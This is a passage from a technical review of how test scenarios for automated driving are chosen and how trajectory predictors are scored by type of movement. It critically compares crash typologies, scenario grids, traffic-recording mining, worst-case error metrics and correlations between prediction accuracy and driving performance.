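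Some crashes could fit more than one type. In about half of the two-vehicle crashes with a stopped lead vehicle, that vehicle had braked to a stop before it was hit. If Najm and colleagues had counted these crashes as "decelerating", that type would have increased from 347,000 two-vehicle crashes to roughly 743,000.

The typology has no separate types for cut-ins, cut-outs, merging or congestion. An older General Motors list of 44 crashes, which Najm and colleagues drew on, does include the cut-out, in which the middle of three cars pulls out at the last moment and the rear car hits the front one. Police reports also lack much of what a tester needs. For 65% of the light vehicles, the database did not show what the driver did to avoid the crash. Crash records are therefore more useful for choosing which types to test than for setting the speeds and gaps in the tests.

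*Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) updated the US figures and grouped the scenario types. Nine groups covered 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes. These figures describe crashes involving human drivers, and an automated vehicle may fail in situations that people handle easily. ISO's *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025), a technical report on such lists, does not cover test scenarios for automated driving.

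### Combining roads and manoeuvres

A list can also start from the ways one vehicle can interfere with another. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and covers what can disturb each. Low sun can disturb perception, another vehicle's movement can disturb the decision, and a crosswind can disturb the car's motion.

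For disturbances by other vehicles, the association proceeds as follows:

1. It divides roads into sections without a junction, merge sections, branch sections (where a lane splits off) and intersections.
2. It lists what the ego vehicle can do: keep its lane, change lane or turn.
3. It lists where other vehicles can be and whether they go straight, change lane or turn.
4. It crosses the three lists and keeps the combinations in which the other vehicle could obstruct the ego vehicle.

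The result is a grid of 58 combinations: 16 for roads without a junction, 12 for merge sections, 12 for branch sections and 18 for intersections. Part of it appears below, with an example in each cell.

| Road section | Ego vehicle | Other vehicle goes straight | Other vehicle changes lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junction | Keeps its lane | The vehicle ahead decelerates | Cut-in (No. 4 in the grid) or cut-out |
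| No junction | Changes lane | A faster vehicle comes up behind in the new lane | Both vehicles move into the same lane |
| Merge | Keeps its lane | The vehicle ahead brakes near the slip road | A vehicle merges in front of the ego vehicle |
| Merge | Changes lane | The ego vehicle merges and a vehicle on the main road does not make room | The ego vehicle and another vehicle move into the same gap |

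Sudden braking, cut-ins and cut-outs fall in the first row, where the ego vehicle keeps its lane. Merging takes up two rows because either the ego vehicle or the other vehicle can merge. Each cell can cover several arrangements, since the other vehicle may be ahead, behind or alongside. A cut-out also involves one more vehicle, the slower one that comes into view. Congestion has no cell because it is not a manoeuvre.

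Testers then add the other disturbances to these basic scenarios, for example by repeating a cut-in with the sun shining into the camera. A separate, smaller grid covers pedestrians. It combines two kinds of road, two ego-vehicle manoeuvres on each, and two pedestrian behaviours (already in the ego vehicle's path, or moving into it), which gives eight scenarios.

ISO 34502, which the British Standards Institution publishes as *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, also takes a scenario-based approach but applies only to limited-access highways. Its grid of scenarios is smaller because these roads generally have no intersections. Three kinds of road section, two ego-vehicle manoeuvres and four actions by the other vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating) give 24 combinations.

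A grid's main advantage is that it includes combinations nobody has recorded, but it is only as complete as its categories. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association describes its grid as comprehensive for interactions between two vehicles. The association treats longer chains of events separately, such as when the vehicle ahead brakes, the ego vehicle starts to swerve into a gap and a third vehicle moves into the same gap. It also leaves out situations that are not yet critical, such as driving behind a lorry with a badly secured load, because it considers anticipating them a matter for competition between manufacturers.

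### Searching recorded traffic

Unlike the other two sources, recordings of everyday traffic contain exact speeds and gaps, including those from risky moments that ended without a crash. Researchers search these recordings for scenarios, a process they call scenario mining.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) uses highD, a public collection of vehicle movements that researchers extracted from drone videos of six places on German motorways. Treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle gave 109,986 views of the traffic. In the mining method the paper describes, software first attaches tags with start and end times, such as "changing lane", "braking" or "leading vehicle", and then looks for combinations of them. A cut-in, for instance, is a lane change after which the vehicle is directly ahead of the ego vehicle.

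Most of the events found this way are harmless, so de Gelder and Op den Camp added conditions to keep the more demanding ones. One condition uses time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed.

| Scenario type | Found | Condition for keeping it | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 2,992 | Other vehicle below 95% of the ego vehicle's speed, headway under 2 seconds | 362 |
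| Cut-out | 3,069 | A vehicle slower than the ego vehicle is ahead of the one that leaves | 819 |
| Vehicle ahead decelerates | 20,351 | Deceleration above 2 metres per second squared | 482 |

The conditions removed 88% of the cut-ins and 98% of the decelerations. There is no natural cutoff for such conditions. At 30 metres per second, a headway of 2 seconds is a gap of 60 metres, while *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* counts only vehicles within 25 metres. A vehicle that moves in 40 metres ahead can be a cut-in under the first definition but not the second. The looser definition includes more easy cases, which can raise a system's score for cut-ins even if the system hasn't changed.

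Mao (2026), in *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, also searched highD for risky cut-ins, using two rules. One required a headway below 3 seconds after the lane change. The other measured surprise, meaning how far a vehicle's movement departed from a constant-speed forecast. Of the 1,225 events found, 941 met both rules, 275 met only the headway rule and 9 met only the surprise rule.

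Mao then compared the rules with labels assigned by hand, and headway matched them best. Its average precision, which averages precision over all possible thresholds, was 0.982, against 0.949 for the best surprise measure. But the labels also appear to have relied on the 3-second limit, which would favour headway in this comparison. Mao's example of a borderline event, with a headway of 2.7 seconds, was labelled "critical" even though it was not close to a crash.

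The same problem can affect tests of warning systems. If testers select dangerous cases by a TTC below 3 seconds, a system that warns whenever TTC falls below 3 seconds will have perfect recall, even if it misses dangers that TTC does not detect.

### Learned risk scores

Newer methods replace fixed rules with a risk score that a neural network learns to predict. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, first calculated a risk value for vehicles in recorded traffic by multiplying two quantities. One represents how likely a driver would think it that the car will enter a given area. It reaches further ahead at higher speeds and widens when the car steers. The other represents how serious a collision with each nearby road user would be:

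cost = baseline + a × ln(1 + ½mv²) + b × ln(1 + ¼mu²)

Here m is mass, v is the other road user's speed, u is the relative speed of the two, and a and b are weights. The cost decreases with distance from the other road user, and the method adds up the costs for all nearby road users.

Xiong and colleagues then trained a network to predict these values a few seconds ahead from past movements and a map. The network scores each scenario in a large collection of recordings, and testers examine the highest-scoring ones first.

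To compare their score with TTC, the researchers used 1/TTC, so that higher values meant more danger. The median of 1/TTC was zero because TTC showed no risk in more than half of the scenarios. The median of the new score was 7.41. This difference does not by itself make the new score better, because TTC is meant to show no risk when no vehicles are on a collision course, and the baseline in the cost formula keeps the new score above zero by design.

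A better test is whether a score ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues checked this on FLUID, a set of recordings from busy urban intersections with risk labels. They did not include TTC in the comparison.

| Measure | AUROC | Average precision | Dangerous cases in the top 100 | Dangerous cases in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned risk score | 0.792 | 0.825 | 95 | 799 |
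| PODAR, an earlier risk model | 0.726 | 0.785 | 89 | 768 |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 0.777 | 98 | 732 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 0.601 | 67 | 584 |

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. The learned score ranked the cases best overall, but time headway did slightly better in the top 100. Probably about 60% of the test cases were dangerous. The AUROC of 0.501 in the last row is no better than chance, and a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of dangerous cases, which that row puts at 0.601. The learned score's top 1,000 contained 799 dangerous cases, about a third more than a random choice would. In ordinary traffic, where danger is rare, far fewer of the highest-scoring cases would be dangerous.

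### Expert layers

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving that ended in 2019, is known for describing scenarios in layers. Experts decide which features of a situation matter and assign each to one of six layers. A cut-in on a motorway could look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout and surface | Straight, dry, three lanes |
| 2 | Signs, barriers and other roadside structures | Speed limit of 120 km/h, crash barrier |
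| 3 | Temporary changes | Roadworks close the right-hand lane |
| 4 | Road users and their movements | A van moves in front of the ego vehicle |
| 5 | Weather and light | Low sun |
| 6 | Digital information | A roadworks warning sent by radio |

To build a list, the experts write down the options in each layer and combine them. With only five options in each of the six layers, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, so the experts have to choose which ones to test. They can use crash data and traffic recordings to guide the choice.

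The layers help testers include conditions such as congestion, which a grid of manoeuvres leaves out, and notice what a test has missed, such as roadworks. But a label like "rain" may be too vague to test. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association argues that testers should describe rain by its physical effects, such as weaker sensor signals and less grip. It also objects that a database like that of PEGASUS cannot guarantee coverage of future events, because the database depends on how much data its builders have collected.

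### From "cut-in" to a single test

An entry such as "cut-in" is too general to run as a test, so developers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each quantity that can vary, and a concrete scenario gives each quantity one value.

The functional scenario in this example is "on a motorway, a slower van moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane". The ranges below are invented, and the single values come from the van in the earlier example.

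| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 22 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the van | 14 to 30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Gap when the van starts to move over | 10 to 80 m | 40 m |
| Sideways speed of the van | 0.3 to 3 m/s | 0.8 m/s |

Testers can run the last column as a test in a simulator or on a test track, but they still have to define what counts as a pass, such as avoiding a collision.

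Trying ten values for each of the four quantities would take 10,000 tests, and a fifth quantity would raise this to 100,000. To reduce the number, developers can take the ranges from recorded traffic, so that they don't test values that rarely occur. They can also use importance sampling, which means running more tests in the dangerous part of the ranges and giving each of those tests less weight when estimating the overall risk.

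### How simplified tests distort results

Describing a scenario with a few numbers leaves out much of what the vehicles did. De Gelder and Op den Camp measured this loss for the cut-ins, cut-outs and decelerations they had kept from highD. They started with the quantities that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses for these three types.

The researchers simulated two versions of each scenario, one with the other vehicles moving as recorded and one with their movements simplified. They used four simple models of braking behaviour, one at a time, to drive the ego vehicle. The recordings contained no crashes, so the researchers repeated each scenario with ten starting headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, to produce some failures. They tried three definitions of failure, including a collision and a time to collision below 1 second.

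They then used an F1 score to measure how well the two versions agreed. A failure in both versions counted as correct, a failure only in the simplified version as a false alarm, and a failure only in the recorded version as a miss. A low F1 means the simplified test is a poor substitute for the recording, regardless of how good the braking model is.

The results differed between scenario types:

- In cut-ins, agreement improved when the simplified version included the other vehicle's average acceleration. It generally fell when that vehicle jumped into the lane instantly, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed tests it would otherwise have passed.
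- In cut-outs, a version with constant speeds and an instant lane change had an F1 close to zero for the two more cautious braking models, because it missed most of their failures. These models rarely failed (one had 21 collisions in 8,190 simulations), so a few disagreements had a large effect.
- In decelerations, the regulation's version uses the starting speed, the final speed and the average deceleration. It missed many failures, although agreement was perfect for one braking model under two of the definitions.

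Averaging a vehicle's braking over time can make a dangerous scenario look safe. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows from 30 to 20 metres per second by braking at 5 metres per second squared for two seconds, then holds its speed for two more. It covers 90 metres in the four seconds. In a simplified version that spreads the same loss of speed evenly over the four seconds, it covers 100 metres. This gives the ego vehicle 10 metres of extra room, which may be enough for it to pass a test in which it would otherwise have collided.

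A comparison between scenario types can therefore mislead even if every simulation runs correctly. If the simplified cut-ins are harder than the real ones and the simplified decelerations are easier, a system that is equally good at both will look worse at cut-ins, and one that is worse at decelerations could appear equally good at both. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the chosen quantities. They also suggest replaying unsimplified recordings alongside the simplified tests.

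### Cases that fit two types

Lists differ in how they treat a merge that is also a cut-in. The Japanese grid separates the two by road section, so such a case counts as a merge. The US typology has no type for either. In lists that use tags, the case can have both, but then the counts for each type add up to more than the number of cases.

How a list classifies cases that are both merges and cut-ins can change how consistent a system looks across scenarios. In a hypothetical test, a system catches 95 of 100 dangerous cut-ins away from slip roads, 63 of 70 dangerous merges that are not cut-ins, and 15 of 30 dangerous cases that are both.

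| Where the 30 shared cases go | Recall in cut-ins | Recall in merging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging only | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Cut-ins only | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The system is the same in all three rows. The most useful finding is that it catches only half of the shared cases, but none of the rows shows this. A separate row for the shared cases would show it, if there are enough of them.

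Braking in congestion raises a similar problem, but braking is a manoeuvre and congestion is a state of traffic. Testers can label each case for both and report braking in free-flowing traffic separately from braking in congestion. If they use a single list instead, they need a fixed order of priority, like the one Najm and colleagues used, or two people may file the same recording under different types.

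### How complete a list is

A list can cover every case and still be a poor basis for testing. The 36 named types in the US typology cover 99.4% of the crashes, and the rest fall under "other". But a system could pass a few tests of each type and still fail at speeds or gaps that nobody tried.

One way to look for missing types is to compare a list with data not used to build it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association checks its grid against crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan, including the typology of Najm and colleagues. A crash that fits no cell would reveal a missing type. The check cannot reveal types that are also missing from the crash data, such as those that would be difficult only for automated vehicles.

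Another way to judge whether a list is complete is to track how often new scenario types appear as the data grow. Waymo (2022) reports that repeated searches, together with more than ten years of road testing, produce a database that converges to a representative set. The set covers situations in which its car has to respond to another road user, within the area and conditions where the service operates. Finding fewer new types is encouraging, but it can also mean that the search method does not recognise unfamiliar situations.

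Statistics can put a limit on how common an unrecorded scenario type might be. If a type occurs at random at an average rate of r per kilometre, the probability of never seeing it in d kilometres is e^(−rd), which falls to 5% when rd is about 3. A type that has not appeared in a million kilometres therefore probably has a rate below 3 per million kilometres. A fleet that drives a billion kilometres a year could still meet it up to 3,000 times a year.

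That limit applies to one type that someone has already thought of. For types that nobody has thought of, the Good–Turing estimate from statistics gives a rough probability that the next case will belong to an unseen type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 10,000 recorded scenarios include 12 types that appear only once, the probability is about 0.12%, and a fleet that meets 1,000 scenarios a day would meet a new type about once a day. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the recordings, so it does not apply to a new city. It also does not measure how dangerous the missing types are.

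Rare types of scenario can matter far more than their frequency suggests. Xiong and colleagues cite work at Waymo that picked out 11 kinds of rare scenario from 6.4 million miles of driving, which together made up 0.03% of the data. One was a flock of birds crossing the road. The 58-cell grid of vehicle manoeuvres does not include this, although the Japanese framework lists animals separately among the things a sensor must recognise.

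## Prediction error by type of movement in recorded traffic

Several research groups have sorted public recordings of traffic by type of movement and measured prediction error for each type. In these open-loop tests, a predictor receives a second or two of a recording and forecasts the next few seconds. The categories seldom match merging, cut-ins, sudden braking and congestion exactly. Most describe how a vehicle moved, such as turning or braking, without indicating whether it got in the ego vehicle's way.

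### A strong model that did worst on ordinary traffic

In 2022, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues compared three models on a large Waymo dataset, in which a model is given one second of movement and forecasts the next eight. The simplest model assumes that every road user keeps a constant velocity. The second, a neural network for sequences called an LSTM, uses only the past movement of the road user it is forecasting. MotionCNN, which came third in Waymo's prediction challenge, also uses the map and the surrounding road users.

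The challenge covers only about 7% of the dataset's trajectories, which Waymo selected to include interesting behaviour. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored the models on that subset, on the remaining trajectories, and on several types of movement. These are the minADE figures for vehicles, in metres.

| Vehicles | Constant velocity | LSTM | MotionCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge subset | 3.893 | 2.025 | 1.482 |
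| All others | 0.640 | 0.391 | 0.806 |
| Stationary throughout | 0 | 0.030 | 0.629 |
| Stationary, then starting | 0.821 | 0.828 | 1.058 |
| Moving, then stopping | 1.442 | 0.581 | 0.861 |
| Not following a straight path | 2.747 | 1.693 | 1.297 |
| Detected only 0.1 seconds before the forecast | 1.316 | 1.449 | 2.745 |

MotionCNN had the lowest error in the challenge subset and the highest outside it. The same was true for cyclists. MotionCNN predicted movement for vehicles that never moved, even though only the best of its six paths counted. Its pooled error would be lower than the LSTM's only if more than 43% of the vehicles were in the challenge subset.

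Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out, however, that the models had different training data. The LSTM learned from all the trajectories and MotionCNN only from the challenge subset, where stationary vehicles made up about 0.1% of the cases, compared with 53% in the full dataset. The results therefore show that a good score on selected cases is weak evidence of accuracy on the cases left out. They don't show that MotionCNN's design is worse for ordinary traffic, because training it on all the data might have removed the problem.

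The constant-velocity model uses no training data, so its errors help to show how difficult each group is. Its error was six times as large in the challenge subset as outside it, while MotionCNN's was less than twice as large. MotionCNN's smaller relative difference was partly due to its poor performance on easy cases, so it was not a sign of robustness.

The row for vehicles that start moving is also misleading. The constant-velocity model has the lowest error there, although it can never predict that a stationary vehicle will start. If a vehicle waits for seven of the eight seconds, a forecast that it will stay still has a small average error but misses the start, which is the event that matters.

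The difference in error between the models also depends on how far ahead they predict. For vehicles in the challenge subset, the average error over the first 1.1 seconds was 0.223 metres for the LSTM and 0.219 metres for MotionCNN. Over 7.6 seconds, it was 5.313 metres for the LSTM and 3.640 metres for MotionCNN. In these cases, the more complex MotionCNN would add almost no accuracy to a collision warning system that forecasts about a second ahead, but it could make a planner's longer forecasts much more accurate.

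### Twelve groups of very unequal size

Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, divided the validation set of Argoverse, another public driving dataset, into 12 groups. They used three criteria: whether the road nearby included a turn at an intersection, whether the vehicle travelled less than 28.8 metres in the three seconds to be predicted, and how large the tested models' errors were on average. The hardest 10% of cases by that average formed the "hard" groups. The numbers of cases were:

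| | Turn, short path | Turn, long path | Cruising, short path | Cruising, long path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,230 | 1,124 | 248 | 345 |
| Medium | 8,424 | 4,179 | 1,565 | 3,594 |
| Easy | 5,106 | 4,581 | 2,544 | 5,532 |

The largest group has 34 times as many cases as the smallest. If errors varied equally within both groups, the standard error of the average error would be almost six times as large for the smallest group.

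None of the groups isolates sudden braking or congestion. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared still covers 33 metres in three seconds, so its path counts as long. The path of a car crawling in a queue counts as short, but so does the path of any other slow-moving car.

Splitting the data revealed differences between models that looked equal overall. Three of the five models had a minFDE of 1.08 metres on the whole validation set, but in hard turns with long paths, one of them, MMTransformer, had 4.30 metres and the other two had 4.51 and 4.80. HiVT, the most accurate model overall at 0.96 metres, had 4.34 metres in those turns, slightly worse than MMTransformer.

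Ranks changed more on a different measure, the share of predicted paths that were admissible. An admissible path stayed on the drivable area, pointed in the lane's direction and involved a normal acceleration. HiVT came first in all four easy groups and last in three of the four hard ones. Some of the margins were tiny, so the change in rank makes the difference in scores look larger than it was. In easy cruising with short paths, for example, HiVT's share was 0.971 and MMTransformer's was 0.970.

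The admissibility test can also reject accurate forecasts of emergency braking. Chen and colleagues set the normal range of acceleration at −2 to 1.47 metres per second squared, so a forecast that the vehicle ahead will brake at 6 metres per second squared can fail the test even if the vehicle does brake that hard.

### Braking, lane changes and sharp turns

More recently, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) reported results for movements closer to sudden braking and cut-ins. Their paper, *SAIL*, presents a predictor designed to do better on rare and difficult movements. They tested it on nuScenes, using two seconds of history to forecast up to six seconds. They sorted vehicles by jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and yaw rate (the speed at which a vehicle's heading turns) into four unusual types of movement and a "normal" group for the rest.

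The results below are for the six-second forecast, in metres. The comparison method is Q-EANet, a predictor from 2024.

| Movement | minADE, Q-EANet | minADE, SAIL | minFDE, Q-EANet | minFDE, SAIL | Reduction in minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 11% |
| Abrupt deceleration | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 6% |
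| Sharp turn | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 7% |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 14% |
| All | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 11% |

Abrupt lane changes were the hardest to predict for both models. SAIL had a lower minFDE than Q-EANet in every row, but its smallest improvement was for abrupt deceleration, the type closest to sudden braking. The final error for that type was 1.29 times the normal one for Q-EANet and 1.38 times for SAIL. At four and five seconds, SAIL's final errors were about 9 or 10% lower in every group, so the relative gaps between types of movement stayed about the same.

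The table gives no case counts or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether differences such as 6% versus 12% are larger than chance would produce. An abrupt lane change is also not necessarily a cut-in, because the vehicle may be moving out of the ego vehicle's way or be nowhere near it.

The errors look small partly because the table appears to score only the best of the 25 paths that SAIL's standard setting produces for each vehicle. On the full nuScenes test at six seconds, SAIL's final error was 6.45 metres with a single path, 2.42 with the best of five and 1.99 with the best of ten. In the table it is 0.88. One of the 25 paths is likely to include roughly the right amount of braking, but a warning system can't identify which one in advance.

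In examples from the recordings, when a vehicle braked hard, Q-EANet tended to predict a position beyond the point where it stopped. SAIL followed the braking more closely, but in some cases where an obstacle was hidden from view, it predicted nearly constant speed while the real vehicle made an emergency stop. Rao and colleagues suggest radio messages between vehicles as a remedy, because the vehicle's past movement contained too little evidence of the danger.

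Scores for each type of movement have another limitation, because researchers assign the types after seeing what the vehicle did. The abrupt-deceleration group contains only vehicles that braked hard. A model that often predicts hard braking could do well in this group, and its mistaken predictions would appear only in the normal group, where many easy cases would dilute their effect on the score. The score for a manoeuvre therefore resembles recall without precision. To find the equivalent of false alarms, researchers would also need to group the cases by what the model predicted.

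### The ego vehicle's own path

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to systems that plan the ego vehicle's path directly from camera images. It scored these planners on the nuScenes validation set and separately on 689 samples in which the car had to turn. It measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and counted how often the planned path would have hit another vehicle. Two of the comparison methods had the same average distance error.

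| Planner | Distance error, all | Distance error, turns | Collision rate, all | Collision rate, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 0.66 m | 1.13 m | 0.28% | 1.40% |
| PARA-Drive | 0.66 m | 1.08 m | 0.26% | 0.24% |

During turns, AD-MLP's distance error was only 5% higher than PARA-Drive's, but its collision rate was almost six times as high. The direction of the errors probably explains part of this difference, since a one-metre error towards another car is far worse than one away from it. However, the comparison depends on few collisions, about ten for AD-MLP and two for PARA-Drive if each sample counts once.

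Yasarla and colleagues also reported errors for three rarer manoeuvres. VAD-T, one of their starting models, had an error of 1.75 metres when resuming from a stop, 1.32 when overtaking and 1.83 in three-point turns, compared with 0.91 overall. SparseDrive-S, the other starting model, had errors of 0.67, 0.69 and 0.79 metres, compared with 0.65 overall. Its errors are lower and appear to vary much less between manoeuvres, but this may be partly because it receives data on the car's own motion, which VAD-T does not. The researchers left out collision rates for these manoeuvres because there were too few samples for stable results, so the comparison covers distance from a human driver's path but not safety.

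Collecting enough rare cases takes a lot of driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of rare scenarios, reports that an automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the recordings. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of what the search found. Cut-ins are one of the dataset's groups, and motorways are especially common in that group.

### Scoring each model's worst few per cent

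Researchers can look only at the cases with the largest errors instead of choosing types of movement. Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for three predictors, AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR, in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*. They sorted the test cases by each model's own error and averaged the error over the worst 1%, 2% and so on, up to 10%. They scored only the path to which each model assigned the highest probability.

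They then combined the three models by averaging their most likely paths, giving more weight to the more confident models. On nuScenes, the final errors in metres were:

| Model | All cases | Own worst 10% | Own worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 8.08 | 23.91 | 38.22 |
| Wayformer | 6.77 | 21.72 | 36.58 |
| MTR | 6.59 | 20.85 | 35.30 |
| All three combined | 5.91 | 18.10 | 30.30 |

On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the combination's final error was only 1% lower than MTR's on average over all cases, but 11% lower in the worst 1% of cases.

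Rao and colleagues used the same measure in one of their tests, scoring the best of five paths. SAIL and an older model, LAformer, both had a final error of 2.42 metres overall. In each model's worst 1% of cases, the final error was 17.21 metres for SAIL and 19.03 for LAformer. A version of MTR had a slightly lower average displacement error than SAIL overall (1.15 metres against 1.18), but a higher one in its worst 1% (7.84 against 6.84). These differences could matter for safety, because an error of 17 metres can place a car on the wrong side of a junction.

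Worst-percent scores measure how large a model's largest errors are, but unlike scores for each manoeuvre, they do not show what kind of traffic causes them. They are also circular as evidence that a model struggles with "hard cases", because the hard cases are defined as those where the model's errors are largest. A model's error on its worst 5% of cases is always at least as high as its average error, so a gap between the two would appear even if the model were equally good at merging, braking and everything else.

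Thuremella and colleagues found that the worst-predicted tenth of cases varied widely between three models. Only 15 to 18% of each model's worst tenth was also in the worst tenth of both other models, and about a third was in neither. On MTR's worst tenth, MTR's final error was 20.85 metres, compared with 13.91 for AutoBot and 13.77 for Wayformer. AutoBot is the weakest of the three overall, but it looks far better than MTR on these cases because the researchers selected them for MTR's large errors.

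Some of the cases in MTR's worst tenth were difficult for all three models. AutoBot's error on them was 1.7 times its usual level, and Wayformer's was twice its usual level. If the models' failures had been unrelated, all three would have shared only about 1% of the cases in each model's worst tenth. MTR's worst tenth therefore mixes generally difficult cases with cases that only MTR got badly wrong.

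Selecting cases by another model's errors allows every model to be tested on the same group, but it introduces a bias. Rao and colleagues selected hard cases by the errors of Trajectron++, an older predictor. On the hardest 1% of cases in a two-second forecast, SAIL had a final error of 1.58 metres, compared with 4.43 metres for a modified version of Trajectron++. The modified version probably shares many of the original's weaknesses, so a test built from the original's failures puts it at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the errors of all five tested models, but each model's errors still affected which cases counted as hard.

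Groups based on manoeuvres avoid this problem if researchers fix the definitions before testing. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then counts as hard braking whichever model is being tested. However, a broad manoeuvre group can contain mostly easy cases. Researchers can combine the two methods by reporting the worst 5% within each type of manoeuvre, if each type has enough cases.

### Difficult cases are not the same as dangerous ones

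A large prediction error does not mean the situation was dangerous. Rao and colleagues checked this by selecting three groups of cases from nuScenes: the 5% with the largest errors from Trajectron++, the 5% with the highest collision risk and the 5% with the most complex movement. They measured risk as the highest inverse time to collision (1/TTC) between the vehicle and any other road user.

The Jaccard similarity of each pair of groups is the number of cases in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The right-hand column shows the similarity that two unrelated groups of the same sizes would have.

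| Groups | Top 5% | Top 20% | By chance, top 5% / top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and collision risk | 1.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% / 11.1% |
| Error and complex movement | 4.8% | 13.0% | 2.6% / 11.1% |
| Collision risk and complex movement | 5.7% | 17.0% | 2.6% / 11.1% |

The cases with the largest errors and the riskiest cases overlapped no more than two randomly chosen groups would, and in the top 5% they overlapped less than that. A developer who improved a model only on its largest errors could therefore miss most of the riskiest cases.

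One explanation, from Rao and colleagues, is that some very risky driving is easy to predict. A car that follows another too closely at a steady speed is in danger, but its path over the next second or two is simple. Consistent with this, their own model had a lower final error for the riskiest 1% of cases than for the riskiest 2%, both at two seconds (0.40 against 0.48 metres) and at six (1.50 against 1.70 metres). Risky cases were still harder to predict than ordinary ones. Outside the riskiest 5%, the final error was 0.19 metres at two seconds and 0.79 at six.

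The result depends on how the researchers measured risk. Because TTC misses some dangers, a different measure might overlap more with prediction error.

### Whether smaller errors go with better driving

Da and colleagues tested whether the car drives better in scenarios where predictions are more accurate. They gave the forecasts of MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer to the same planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios, and combined travel time, comfort and collisions into one performance score for each drive. For each predictor, they then calculated the correlation between prediction accuracy and this score across the scenarios. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no linear relation.

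Da and colleagues correlated driving performance with negated ADE, so a higher number meant a more accurate forecast. The correlations were −0.34 for MTR, −0.37 for AutoBot and −0.40 for Wayformer, so the car tended to drive worse in scenarios where the predictor's error was lower.

This doesn't mean that making a predictor less accurate would improve the driving. The correlations compare different scenarios using the same predictor, and scenarios differ in many ways. One possible explanation is that speed affects both error and progress. On a fast, open road, vehicles cover more ground, so errors in metres tend to be larger, but the ego vehicle also makes good progress. In congestion, errors may be small while progress is poor. The separate results fit this explanation, since negated ADE had a correlation of about −0.3 with efficiency but only 0.02 to 0.12 with collisions.

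Da and colleagues propose a score that changes with the scenario. In a simple scene it mostly rewards accuracy, and in a critical one it mostly rewards diversity, meaning how widely the predicted paths spread out. The reasoning is that a planner at a busy junction needs to know about every manoeuvre another driver might make, including those the driver doesn't make in the end. The formula is:

score = P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE

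A neural network estimates P, the probability that the scene is critical, from the movements of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. The network had a precision of 89% on separate simulated scenarios. Diversity is proportional to the area of an ellipse fitted around the predicted positions, averaged over time. In one example, two predictors had diversities of 0.346 and 0.056 for the same scene. If both had an ADE of 2 metres and P were 0.9, their scores would be 0.11 and −0.15, so the predictor with the wider spread would rank higher. If P were 0.1, the scores would be almost equal, at −1.77 and −1.79.

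The correlations with overall driving performance were:

| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated ADE | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Scenario-weighted score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

The scenario-weighted score was the only measure that correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, but the correlations were weak. Based on the squared correlations, the score accounts for about 3 to 7% of the variation in driving performance and less than 3% of the variation in collisions alone.

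It is also unclear why the new score works. For MTR and Wayformer, accuracy and diversity each correlated negatively with driving performance. Adding them with fixed positive weights would have given another negative correlation, so the positive one must come from changes in P between scenes. The same forecast scores higher whenever P rises, because diversity raises the score and ADE lowers it. The score may therefore partly reflect the type of scene rather than the quality of the forecast. Da and colleagues found that the consistent positive correlation disappeared without the scene classifier, which fits this concern but doesn't confirm it.

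Judging a measure by these correlations has another problem. Without the minus sign, ADE correlates with driving performance at +0.34 to +0.40, which is higher than the new score's correlation. Taken literally, this would favour the predictor with the largest errors. A more convincing test would compare many predictors in the same scenarios to check whether better scores go with better driving. Da and colleagues used three learned predictors and a single planner, which is too few for that. *Closing the Loop* (2025) argues that driving performance depends on how the predictor and planner work together, and therefore pairs several predictors with different planners.

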